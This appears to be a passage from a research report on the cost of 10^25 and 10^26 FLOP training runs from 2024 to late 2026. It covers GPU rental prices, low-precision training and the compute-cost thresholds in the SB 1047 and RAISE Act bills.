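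The Llama run also shows that 10^26 FLOP had become feasible. Meta used at most 16,384 of its cluster's roughly 24,000 H100s for this model. With that many chips throughout, the run's 30.84 million GPU-hours would take 78 days. At the same efficiency, the full cluster would have finished 10^26 FLOP in less than five months, compared with about a year on the A100 cluster that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4.

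### The dollar figures in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

While H100 rents were at these levels, legislators in California began to add dollar amounts to thresholds that had so far counted only operations. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions before training. The bill's definition of a covered model had no dollar figure when the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analysed it. A later amendment added one, so that a model had to meet both the dollar threshold and the threshold of 10^26 operations to be covered, as *SB 1047 Is Weakened* noted with regret. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the dollar threshold was meant to exclude models made by small companies.

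As passed by both chambers in August 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer had to calculate the cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", regardless of what it actually paid or how prices changed later. The bill also covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model.

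The bill's dollar amounts would have risen with Californian consumer prices from 2026. A state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold, as Inside Global Tech noted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed the state legislature in June 2025, grew out of the failed Californian bill, according to Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (2025). According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the act again defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and it applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

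A second kind of frontier model was made by knowledge distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The wording quoted in *RTFB the RAISE Act* set no minimum number of operations for these models and required only a compute cost of more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also mentions a requirement that a developer must have spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model. Since any other frontier model had to cost more than $100 million, this requirement could affect only distilled ones.

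The New York State Senate's first text of the bill defined compute cost to include all compute "used in training a model". The final bill, from June 2025, counted only the final training run, which leaves out experiments and failed attempts. It also replaced average market prices with average published market prices of cloud computing in the United States. Published prices are mostly on-demand prices, so this would usually have produced a higher cost than contract rents.

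Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but with an agreement to remove the compute-cost thresholds, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026). It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the cost test for developers with a test of annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 has the same two conditions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer ever had to comply with either state's dollar figures for compute.

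### Did 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million?

The run would have exceeded the dollar limit for anyone renting H100s in the first half of 2024. It cost between $154 million and $218 million at contract rents, and $274 million at the second quarter's on-demand price. At Voltage Park's price of $1.89 per GPU-hour, it would still have cost $133 million. Older A100s would also have put the run over the limit, at $245 million even at Lambda's low 2022 price of $1.10 per GPU-hour.

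Under the standard assumption, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million when an H100 rents for $1.42 an hour. At the efficiency of the Llama run, the rent would have to be $1.23. Better engineering alone could not have brought the cost down to $100 million in mid-2024. Even at $2.20 an hour, the bottom of the contract range, a developer would have needed 62% utilisation, and Google's 46% for PaLM is among the highest published figures for a large run.

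The $100 million condition in SB 1047 therefore made no difference at the prices of the time, because training any model with more than 10^26 operations on rented H100s cost more than $100 million. At the contract rents of mid-2024, $100 million bought between 5.7 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The condition would have mattered only if the state agency had lowered the operations threshold below that range, or if rents had fallen by more than a third.

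The other dollar figures corresponded to much smaller runs. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations cost $46 million to $53 million at mid-2024 contract rents, around five times the $10 million figure in SB 1047. The RAISE Act's $5 million figure for distilled models would have paid for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the same rents, less than a third of the European threshold.

For a company that owned its chips, the true cost could be above or below $100 million. Pascal put the 2023 price of a server with eight H100s at $300,000 to $380,000, and estimated that power and hosting made up 10% to 15% of a cluster's total cost. If the servers work around the clock for four years, a GPU-hour costs $1.19 to $1.59 and the 10^26 FLOP run costs $83 million to $112 million, excluding the cost of capital and of the network between servers. If the servers last only two years, the cost doubles and clearly exceeds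 the limit.

Under SB 1047, however, a company that owned its hardware could not have used these lower figures. The bill valued every training run at the market price of cloud computing, so a company that spent $85 million on 10^26 FLOP in its own data centre would have had to report at least $154 million, the same as a company that rented.

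## Mid-2024 to October 2025: falling rents and lower-precision training

One-year contracts for H100s cost $2.20 to $2.50 per GPU-hour in the second quarter of 2024. By October 2025 the price had fallen to $1.70, according to SemiAnalysis, before rents began to rise again. At that price and the standard assumption of 40% utilisation, a 10^25 FLOP run cost $11.9 million and a 10^26 FLOP run $119 million. Developers who trained with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could bring the cost of the 10^25 FLOP run below $10 million.

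### The fall in H100 rents

Few dated prices exist for the months in between, and they come from different parts of the market. *$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024) reports the lowest, from auctions of spare capacity, where customers who wanted a few H100s for days or weeks could get them for $1 to $2 an hour in August 2024. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) quotes Silicon Data's index of rental prices at $3.06 for September 2024 and $2.36 for June 2025.

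| Date | Terms | Rent per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | One-year contract | $2.20–2.50 | $15–18 million | $154–176 million |
| August 2024 | Auction, days to weeks | $1.00–2.00 | $7–14 million | $70–140 million |
| September 2024 | Silicon Data index | $3.06 | $21 million | $215 million |
| June 2025 | Silicon Data index | $2.36 | $17 million | $166 million |
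| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $11.9 million | $119 million |

Nobody could have carried out a threshold run at the auction prices, which were for small clusters and short periods. SemiAnalysis notes that many rental indices rely on posted prices, which may explain why Silicon Data's figures are well above the contract rents. From the middle of the 2024 range, contract rents fell 28% in about 17 months, or roughly 20% a year. Crosley's headline instead gives a 64% fall from a peak of $8 in late 2024, but Cheah dates the $8 price to 2023.

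In June 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) cut the on-demand price of H100s by 44% and that of H200s (H100s with more memory) by 25%. Customers who committed to H100s for a year or more saved up to 45%. AWS attributed the cuts to savings from its growing scale, but said in the same announcement that GPUs were scarce.

The cuts probably brought AWS's prices closer to market prices that had already fallen. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) had reported the previous October that large clouds charged far more for GPUs than neoclouds did, and SemiAnalysis finds that posted prices often change only after contract prices have.

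### Why H100s became cheaper

Many of the H100s that companies ordered during the 2023 shortage arrived in 2024, when some of the buyers no longer needed them. Start-ups had planned to train their own models from scratch, but Meta and others then released capable models that anyone could download, and adapting one of these was much cheaper. Cheah estimated that such fine-tuning took four servers or fewer, usually one, while training even a small model from scratch took at least 16. He also estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world still wanted 16 or more H100 servers for training, while more than 50 clusters of that size existed. Meanwhile, the largest developers were building their own data centres and leaving the public clouds.

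Customers reselling unused hours added to the supply. In 2023 cloud companies had pushed customers to commit to three to five years at more than $4 an hour, typically with at least half the money due in advance. A start-up that had finished training its model, or had given up, could resell its remaining hours through a marketplace. Since it had already paid, it gained from any rent it could get, and many resellers undercut the market rather than leave chips idle.

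According to SemiAnalysis, neoclouds had plenty of chips until late 2025 and likewise bid against each other for customers, because an idle chip earned nothing and the newer Blackwell generation was about to reduce its value. Most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably once Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB200, were widely available.

### Cheah's argument that the bubble had burst

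Cheah wrote his article in October 2024 to warn investors against buying new H100s. The company he co-founded, Featherless.AI, runs open models for customers and so benefits from cheap GPUs.

Cheah based his argument on a break-even calculation. He estimated that an H100 in a data centre cost about $50,000 to buy and set up, before electricity and cooling. He assumed it would work for five years and be rented all the time, at a rent that gradually halved. Under these assumptions, an owner needed a starting rent above $2.85 an hour to earn a better return than the stock market, and would lose money if it was below $1.65. Rents had dropped to about $2.85 by the start of 2024 and kept falling, by Cheah's account at least 40% a year. He wrote that NVIDIA had projected $4 an hour for four years.

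Cheah predicted that new H100 clusters would struggle to make money and that some investors would take losses, because too few customers would pay $3 or more and prices below $2.25 might not cover costs. He expected large clusters with fast networks to keep renting for $2.90 or more, since the few teams that needed them had no alternative. He also expected cheap H100s to speed up the adoption of open models.

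Rents fell, as he predicted, but more slowly. A fall of 40% a year from $2.85 would have brought them to about $1.15 by October 2025, a third below the actual one-year contract price of $1.70. The premium for large clusters is also hard to reconcile with that price, although the very largest clusters may have cost more than a typical contract.

His break-even rent was too high for later buyers because H100s became cheaper. In August 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) put the full price of a server with eight H100s at $250,000 for a large cloud company, or about $31,000 per chip, including the server's share of networking and storage. It used an ownership cost of $1.42 per GPU-hour, so a company with costs this low could still make a small profit at a rent of $1.70.

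### How 8-bit training works

Falling rents were only part of the saving in this period, because developers were also moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, known as FP8. A common 8-bit format uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent (the number's order of magnitude) and three for its digits. Neighbouring values are about 7% to 13% apart, compared with less than 1% in the usual 16-bit format. This is too coarse for some parts of training, so developers use 8 bits only where most of the arithmetic takes place, in the multiplication of large matrices. One training step works roughly as follows:

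1. The chips keep a main copy of every parameter in 32 bits.
2. Before a multiplication, the chip divides the parameters and the incoming numbers into blocks. It scales each block so that its largest value fits the 8-bit range, and rounds the results to 8 bits.
3. The chip multiplies the 8-bit numbers, adds up the products at higher precision and reverses the scaling.
4. On the way back through the model, it treats the two multiplications that trace the error to the inputs and to the parameters in the same way.
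5. The training program uses the result for the parameters, at higher precision, to adjust the 32-bit copy.

The 32-bit copy is necessary because a single step usually changes a parameter by much less than 7%. If the parameter were stored only in 8 bits, rounding would erase most of the changes. Developers also use 16 or 32 bits for calculations that are sensitive to rounding but make up little of the total arithmetic, such as normalisation (rescaling the numbers between layers).

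Peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers because they take up half the space of 16-bit ones, so the chip can move twice as many at once. The circuits that multiply them are also smaller, so designers can fit more into the same area. The H100's dense 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, the same as its 16-bit peak with sparsity.

DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3 showed in 2024 that 8-bit training works for a large model, although its training used only about a third of 10^25 FLOP. In September 2025, NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* described 8-bit training as widely adopted.

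An 8-bit operation counts as much towards a legal threshold as a 16-bit one. The European AI Act counts floating-point operations and California's SB 53 counts integer or floating-point operations, but neither adjusts the total for the number of bits. Training a given model on a given number of tokens takes the same number of operations in either format, so switching to 8 bits lowers the cost of reaching a threshold without changing which training runs reach it.

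### What 8-bit training saves

In practice, doubling the chip's peak speed does not halve the cost of training. Only the matrix multiplications run faster. Calculations that remain in 16 or 32 bits take as long as before, and scaling and rounding add time. Exchanging results with other chips does not become twice as fast either.

Patel and Nishball benchmarked H100s and reported utilisation for each format as a share of that format's own peak. The 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak, so the real speed-up can be estimated as twice the 8-bit utilisation divided by the 16-bit utilisation.

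| Model | Number of H100s | 16-bit utilisation | 8-bit utilisation | Speed-up from 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 128 | 54% | 39.5% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2,304 | 54% | 43% | 1.6 |

The largest model, which is also the closest to a threshold run, gained the most. A speed-up of 1.6 times would result if the work that takes three quarters of the training time ran twice as fast and the rest ran at the same speed.

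Training in 8 bits, with a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.6, lowers the cost of the 10^25 FLOP run at $1.70 per GPU-hour from $11.9 million to between $7.5 million and $9.2 million. The 10^26 FLOP run falls from $119 million to between $75 million and $92 million, below the $100 million limit in the RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. But the act relied on published market prices, and at Silicon Data's June 2025 price of $2.36 per GPU-hour, the larger run would still have cost $104 million to $127 million in 8 bits, above the limit.

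The 16-bit figures in the table are well above the standard 40%, mainly because NVIDIA kept improving its software. In January 2024 the GPT-3 benchmark had reached only 34% on the same number of H100s, so the same hardware became over 50% faster within a year. At the October 2025 rent, the 10^25 FLOP run would cost $8.8 million in 16 bits at 54% utilisation, or about $5.5 million in 8 bits at the 43% that the Llama 3 405B benchmark reached. These benchmarks used at most 2,304 chips, though, and Meta's far larger run of the 405B model reached only 38% to 43% in 16 bits.

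### When the GB200 became cheaper than the H100

GB200 chips were expensive and the first systems were unreliable, though they were supposed to make training much cheaper. The GPUs come in racks of 72 that work as one large server. Patel and Nishball put the full price of a rack at about $3.9 million, or $54,000 per GPU. Each GPU draws 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. They found that a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much per hour as an H100, including power and upkeep. It therefore has to train more than 1.6 times as fast to make training cheaper.

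It was above that level by June 2025, according to NVIDIA's own measurements on MLPerf, an industry benchmark of how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. With 512 GPUs, the GB200 finished the Llama 3.1 405B test in 121 minutes and the previous generation took 269, a speed-up of 2.2 times.

Patel and Nishball's early results were less favourable to the GB200. According to UncoverAlpha's *AI compute*, an investor newsletter, they found that it offered no advantage per dollar over the H100 in May 2025, reached 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar in July, and would reach 2.7 times by the end of the year. The newsletter may have confused performance per dollar with speed, because it calls 1.5 "close to the target range" of 1.6 to 1.7. A 2.7-fold advantage per dollar would also require the GB200 to run 4.3 times as fast as the H100, but its peak speed is only 2.5 times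 as high. If the figures are speeds, training on the GB200 still cost slightly more than training on the H100 in July.

The next table treats them as speeds. It starts from an H100 at 40% utilisation and an ownership cost of $1.42 per GPU-hour, at which 10^25 FLOP costs $10.0 million. At 1.6 times that hourly cost, a GB200 costs $2.27 per GPU-hour.

| GB200 result | Speed relative to H100 | Cost of 10^25 FLOP on GB200s |
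|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 1.6 | $10.0 million |
| UncoverAlpha, July 2025 | 1.5 | $10.6 million |
| NVIDIA, June 2025 | 2.2 | $7.3 million |
| UncoverAlpha, forecast for the end of 2025 | 2.7 | $5.9 million |

A two-hour benchmark is little evidence of reliability, which matters a great deal in a run of several months. According to Patel and Nishball, nobody had completed a large training run on GB200s by August 2025, and even the leading developers still relied on H100s, H200s and Google's chips. The copper connections between the 72 GPUs in a rack kept failing, even after long testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. At NVIDIA's speed-up of 2.2, the GB200 would lose its cost advantage if failures wasted about 27% more of its time than of the H100's.

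The GB200 thus became cheaper than the H100 in short benchmarks around the middle of 2025, but the H100 remained the safer choice for a threshold run until at least the autumn. Patel and Nishball expected considerably better software by the end of the year. NVIDIA made a separate comparison from public rental prices and MLPerf results for Llama 3.1 405B, and put the GB200's performance per dollar at almost twice the H100's. By June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) had reported that 8,192 GB200s completed the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark in about seven minutes.

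### Training in 4 bits

Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot. NVIDIA gives a peak 4-bit speed of four times the 16-bit speed for the GB200 and six times for the later GB300. But a 4-bit number can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, so numbers are scaled in blocks to fit this range. If one number in a block is much larger than the rest, many of the others round to zero. NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, reduces this problem by giving every 16 numbers their own scale factor. MXFP4, an industry standard, has one scale factor for every 32 numbers, and it must be a power of two.

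In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit precision and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored about three points lower on coding, which NVIDIA suspected was noise.

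NVIDIA needed several additional techniques for this result. It kept 16% of the linear layers, which do most of the model's multiplication, in 16 bits because training failed when all of them used 4 bits. It also mixed the numbers within a block to spread out extreme values, and rounded some numbers up or down at random so that the errors would cancel on average. Leaving out any of these techniques increased the loss. Switching to 16 bits near the end of training narrowed the remaining gap.

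Two later studies used smaller runs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) tested models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens, and again found that some layers must stay at higher precision. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ten ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 4 bits on 160 billion tokens. Final loss was 0.87% to 6.53% higher than in 16 bits. The smallest increase came from NVFP4 with the last four blocks of layers in 16 bits, and the largest from a version of MXFP4 that did not mix the values within each block of numbers. Mixing them reduced MXFP4's increase to 2.11%. Each figure comes from a single batch of text at the end of training, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

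NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, by far the largest of these, used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of 10^25, so it is uncertain whether 4-bit training works as well for a threshold run. A loss 1% or 2% higher also matters to developers, who use large amounts of compute to lower loss by that much.

The likely saving over 8-bit training is modest. Suppose that three quarters of 16-bit training time goes to multiplications that can run faster, as the speed-up of 1.6 for Llama 3 405B implies. If 84% of this work runs four times as fast on a GB200 and the rest stays in 16 bits, the run takes

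0.25 + 0.75 × (0.16 + 0.84 ÷ 4) = 0.53

of the original time. That is a speed-up of 1.9 over 16-bit training, but only about 1.2 over 8-bit training. NVIDIA's paper was about accuracy and did not try to optimise speed, so this is a rough estimate.

The last table applies these speed-ups to October 2025 rents. The GB200 rent of $2.72 is hypothetical, set at 1.6 times the H100's $1.70, in line with the difference in ownership cost. Customers may well have paid more while the system was new. The GPU-hours for the GB200 use the 2.2-fold speed-up over the H100 that NVIDIA measured.

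| Chip and number format | Rent per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $1.70 | 7.0 million | $11.9 million | $119 million |
| H100, 8-bit | $1.70 | 4.4 million | $7.5 million | $75 million |
| GB200, 16-bit | $2.72 | 3.2 million | $8.7 million | $87 million |
| GB200, 8-bit | $2.72 | 2.0 million | $5.4 million | $54 million |
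| GB200, 4-bit | $2.72 | 1.7 million | $4.6 million | $46 million |

On the GB200, going from 16 to 8 bits saves $3.3 million on the smaller run, and going from 8 to 4 bits saves only another $0.8 million. A developer would have to weigh the second saving against a slightly worse model and the risk of a failed run.

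## November 2025 to December 2026: rents rise again

H100 rents stopped falling in October 2025 and rose for most of the following year. The price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October to $2.35 in March 2026, which raised the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $11.9 million to $16.5 million, assuming the standard 40% utilisation. By early December 2026, the same run cost $20 million to $28 million at the B200 rents reported in four indexes, and a 10^26 FLOP run cost $204 million to $275 million.

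### H100 contracts up to April 2026

The contract rents in the table come from the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. As before, each range covers the middle half of surveyed prices for one-year contracts.

| Month | Rent per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $10–14 million | $102–137 million |
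| December 2025 | $1.45–2.00 | $10–14 million | $102–140 million |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $11–14 million | $105–144 million |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | $13–17 million | $126–165 million |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $14–19 million | $140–190 million |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $15–19 million | $147–190 million |

Most of the increase came in February and March. On-demand H100s sold out in February, so from then on customers could infer little about the cost of a run from the posted price.

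SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that combines posted prices with its contract survey. The index barely changed, from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March. A customer who committed to a year paid 40% less than the composite price in October, but only 16% less in March. With few idle chips left, cloud companies had little reason to offer a discount for commitment. SemiAnalysis heard that some customers got no discount and renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

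TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites sources in China as saying that the 40% figure was too high. A rise of 20% to 30% from $1.70 an hour would give $2.04 to $2.21, or $14 million to $16 million for the smaller run. The Chinese market may have behaved differently, since export controls limit which chips can be sold there.

### Why rents rose

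Blackwell chips did not push H100 rents down as expected, because demand grew faster than supply. Demand grew mainly because people were using AI models more. SemiAnalysis gives most weight to agents, programs that have a model carry out a task in many steps, often with several copies working at once. One request to an agent can generate far more text than a question to a chatbot. The most visible example was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Image and video generation added to demand, as did open models that any company can run on rented chips. AI developers had also raised a lot of money and spent much of it on computing.

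These uses competed with training for the same chips, so a developer planning a threshold run in 2026 was bidding against companies that earned money from every hour of GPU time. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI tools were worth five to ten times what customers paid for them. If that estimate is roughly right, rents could rise a long way before customers cut back.

Memory became much more expensive at the same time. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 to be about four times as high as a year earlier for one common type of memory and about five times as high for another. Server manufacturers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Higher server prices lowered the return cloud companies could expect on new clusters, and some postponed or cancelled deployments. This kept chips off the market just as demand was accelerating. By the spring, customers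 had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

Old chips did not come back onto the market either, because in early 2026 the large AI developers renewed their contracts for H100s and H200s, in some cases for four years. Normally the provider has to find a new customer when a contract ends, which puts downward pressure on rents. When SemiAnalysis tried to find just 64 of these chips, half the providers it asked had none left, and most said none were coming off contract.

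The shortage was worst for customers who needed chips for only a year or so. The largest developers sign contracts for four or five years, often for clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts (about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s). A 50-megawatt cluster could complete 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. Cloud companies prefer these long contracts because lenders accept them as security for loans, so most new chips went to customers who could sign them. A start-up that wanted to rent chips for one training run had to compete for the rest.

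SemiAnalysis has a financial interest in the rental market, since it sells price data and arranges some rentals. But its March forecast that rents were more likely to rise than fall proved right for the next seven months.

### Did a 10^25 FLOP run briefly cost $7 million?

B200 rents rose much faster than H100 rents. Ornn's index of completed rentals put the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. At that rent, a 16-bit run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost $7.1 million, the lowest figure since 2020 apart from the bottom of the 2024 auction range.

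Later Ornn readings come from a Chinese report, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). It gives the price on 23 November and the fall since the peak on 8 November, which together give the peak price. The August figure is a rough calculation from the 48% rise since August that Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*.

| Date in 2026 | Ornn's B200 price | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
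|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | $7.1 million | $71 million |
| Late April | $4.95 | $15 million | $153 million |
| Late August | about $6.10 | $19 million | $190 million |
| 8 November | about $9.95 | $31 million | $307 million |
| 23 November | $9.07 | $28 million | $280 million |

A real training run is unlikely to have cost as little as the March price implies. That price was slightly below the $2.35 an hour that customers were paying for an H100 on a one-year contract, although the B200 is 2.3 times as fast. In the same month, SemiAnalysis found it almost impossible to rent B200s for any length of time, and reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at AWS. At $14 an hour, the run would have cost $43 million, six times as much as at Ornn's price.

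The composite price of $3.68 that SemiAnalysis lists for April is a safer lower bound for the spring than Ornn's $2.31. At $3.68, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $11 million and one of 10^26 FLOP costs $114 million. Ornn may well have recorded some rentals at $2.31. Tunguz notes that prices varied widely between providers and that some still offered B200s for little more than H200s. But 10^25 FLOP takes about 1,300 B200s for 100 days, and there is no sign that anyone could have rented that many at $2.31.

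Tunguz linked the jumps in B200 rents to the release of new AI models, which need the chip's larger memory. The pattern is weak evidence, because developers released major models so often in this period that almost any jump would have been close to one. He also correctly predicted that B200s would stay above $5 over the summer. In May, Semafor reported that traders on the prediction market Kalshi saw a 40% chance that the B200 would rent for at least $5.91 by the end of the week. At that rent, 10^25 FLOP would cost $18 million.

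### Four prices for the same chip

According to the cloud company Spheron, GPU rentals have no central exchange, and providers often keep negotiated rents confidential. Several firms now try to estimate a market price. The exchange operator CME planned to launch futures contracts on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October 2026, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026).

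Second-hand market reports from early December quoted four B200 prices, and the highest was 35% above the lowest.

| Index | B200 rent per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | $8.92 | $28 million | $275 million |
| Platts | $8.24 | $25 million | $254 million |
| Silicon Data | $7.21 | $22 million | $223 million |
| SemiAnalysis composite | $6.62 | $20 million | $204 million |

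The Ornn and SemiAnalysis figures are consistent with what the two firms had reported earlier. Ornn's figure is slightly below its 23 November price. Both indexes rose by 80% between April and December, although their levels differ.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each firm counts as a price. Ornn uses completed rentals. During a shortage, these come mainly from providers that still have chips available, and the customers are often those who need chips most urgently. A provider with a low posted price but no chips left to rent does not affect Ornn's index.

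Such a provider can still lower the SemiAnalysis composite. SemiAnalysis collects prices every hour from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces, and takes a weighted average. Its B200 index uses only these prices, with no contract survey. SemiAnalysis rejects sudden jumps that look implausible, and if a provider's new price is missing, it carries the last one forward for a while. This makes the index steadier but slower to reflect real changes. The average gives more weight to large clouds, which are usually expensive. That probably explains why the H100 version was higher than on-demand prices in 2024, and it makes the low B200 figure somewhat surprising.

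Silicon Data's index covers specialist providers and marketplace listings but not the large clouds, according to the unofficial guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. The guide includes a chart by Silicon Data in which Ornn's H100 index swung far more than Silicon Data's own in May 2026. The two companies compete, but Ornn's index tracks completed rentals, and one would expect such an index to swing more in a market with few of them.

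Platts, the S&P Global price-reporting business best known for its oil prices, began publishing GPU prices only on 1 December. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reported that Platts publishes 16 prices a day, covering on-demand and interruptible rental of the H100, H200, B200 and B300, each priced per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output. The $8.24 is presumably the on-demand price.

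The choice between on-demand and interruptible (spot) rental can change the estimated cost of a run more than the choice of index does. On 28 November Spheron charged $11.06 an hour for a B200 on demand and $5.25 on spot terms, a larger gap than the one between the highest and lowest index. At those prices a 10^25 FLOP run would cost $34 million on demand or $16 million on spot terms.

A developer would need to know the rent for thousands of connected B200s for several months, which none of the four indexes measures exactly. The closest evidence concerns SpaceX, which rents out chips in its own data centres. In late November its large customers, such as Anthropic and Google, were paying about $10 to $12 per GPU-hour for Blackwell chips, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Parekh relays. At those rents, a training run on B200s would cost $31 million to $37 million for 10^25 FLOP and $309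 million to $370 million for 10^26. Either side can end these contracts with 90 days' notice, and a customer who committed for longer would probably have paid less.

Training in 8 bits would have reduced all these figures. With the 1.3- to 1.6-fold speed-up measured on H100s, the 10^25 FLOP run would have cost $14 million to $17 million at Silicon Data's B200 price.

### Why the H100 and the B200 now cost about the same per operation

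Silicon Data's early December price for the H100 was $3.08 an hour. A 10^25 FLOP run takes 7.0 million hours on that chip, so it cost $21.6 million. On a B200 at $7.21 an hour, the run takes 3.1 million hours, so it cost $22.3 million. A 10^25 FLOP run thus cost about $22 million on either chip, and a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $220 million.

This is roughly what to expect when customers can choose between the two chips. If B200s had rented for $5.00, the run would have cost only $15 million on them, and developers would have moved from H100s to B200s. The extra demand would have raised B200 rents, while owners of H100s would have had to lower theirs to keep customers. The run costs the same on either chip when a B200 rents for 2.3 times as much as an H100, because it is 2.3 times as fast. With the H100 at $3.08, the equivalent B200 rent is $7.01, only 3% below Silicon Data's price. An A100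 would have to rent for $0.97 to match them.

Rents took most of the year to reach this point. In April, at SemiAnalysis composite prices, 10^25 FLOP still cost about $11 million on B200s and $20 million on H100s. Rents then rose for both chips, but faster for the B200, until the B200's cost advantage was gone. While chips are scarce, a faster generation saves renters little, because owners can charge for the extra speed.

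The H200 was a large exception to this tendency. On 23 November Ornn's price was $6.53 an hour for the H200 and $9.07 for the B200, which puts a 10^25 FLOP run at $46 million on the H200 and $28 million on the B200. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but it has more memory and reads from it about 1.4 times as fast. Both help with running finished models, the source of much of the new demand. A developer who only wanted to train would have been paying for memory that other customers needed more. SemiAnalysis had already observed in March that H100s could offer the best value for training.

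The rise also reversed the fall in rents of late 2024 and 2025. Silicon Data's H100 index returned to its September 2024 level of $3.08, so a threshold run on H100s at index prices cost as much as it had then.

### Signs of slack in November and December 2026

Rents began to fall in the autumn. By 23 November, Ornn's prices had fallen from their peaks by 8.8% for the B200, 16% for the H200 and 24% for the B300, a later version of the B200 with more memory and about the same 16-bit speed. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the B200 had recovered to $9.52 by 28 November, and that H100 and H200 rents rose in the same week.

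SpaceX made the most conspicuous cut. It lowered the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15.00–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, according to the SemiAnalysis report that Parekh describes. Smaller customers had been paying a premium because they had few alternatives, and the cut removed most of it. At the new rent, a 10^25 FLOP run on chips as fast as the B200 would cost $31–$37 million, down from about $47 million.

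Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX offered them to new customers from early 2027 at around $5.00 per GPU-hour, 23% below Ornn's price at the time. That cluster could complete 10^26 FLOP in two months, which would cost $351 million at that price.

There were smaller signs too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of supply. In its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers suggested that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use. Similar resale preceded the 2024 drop in H100 rents.

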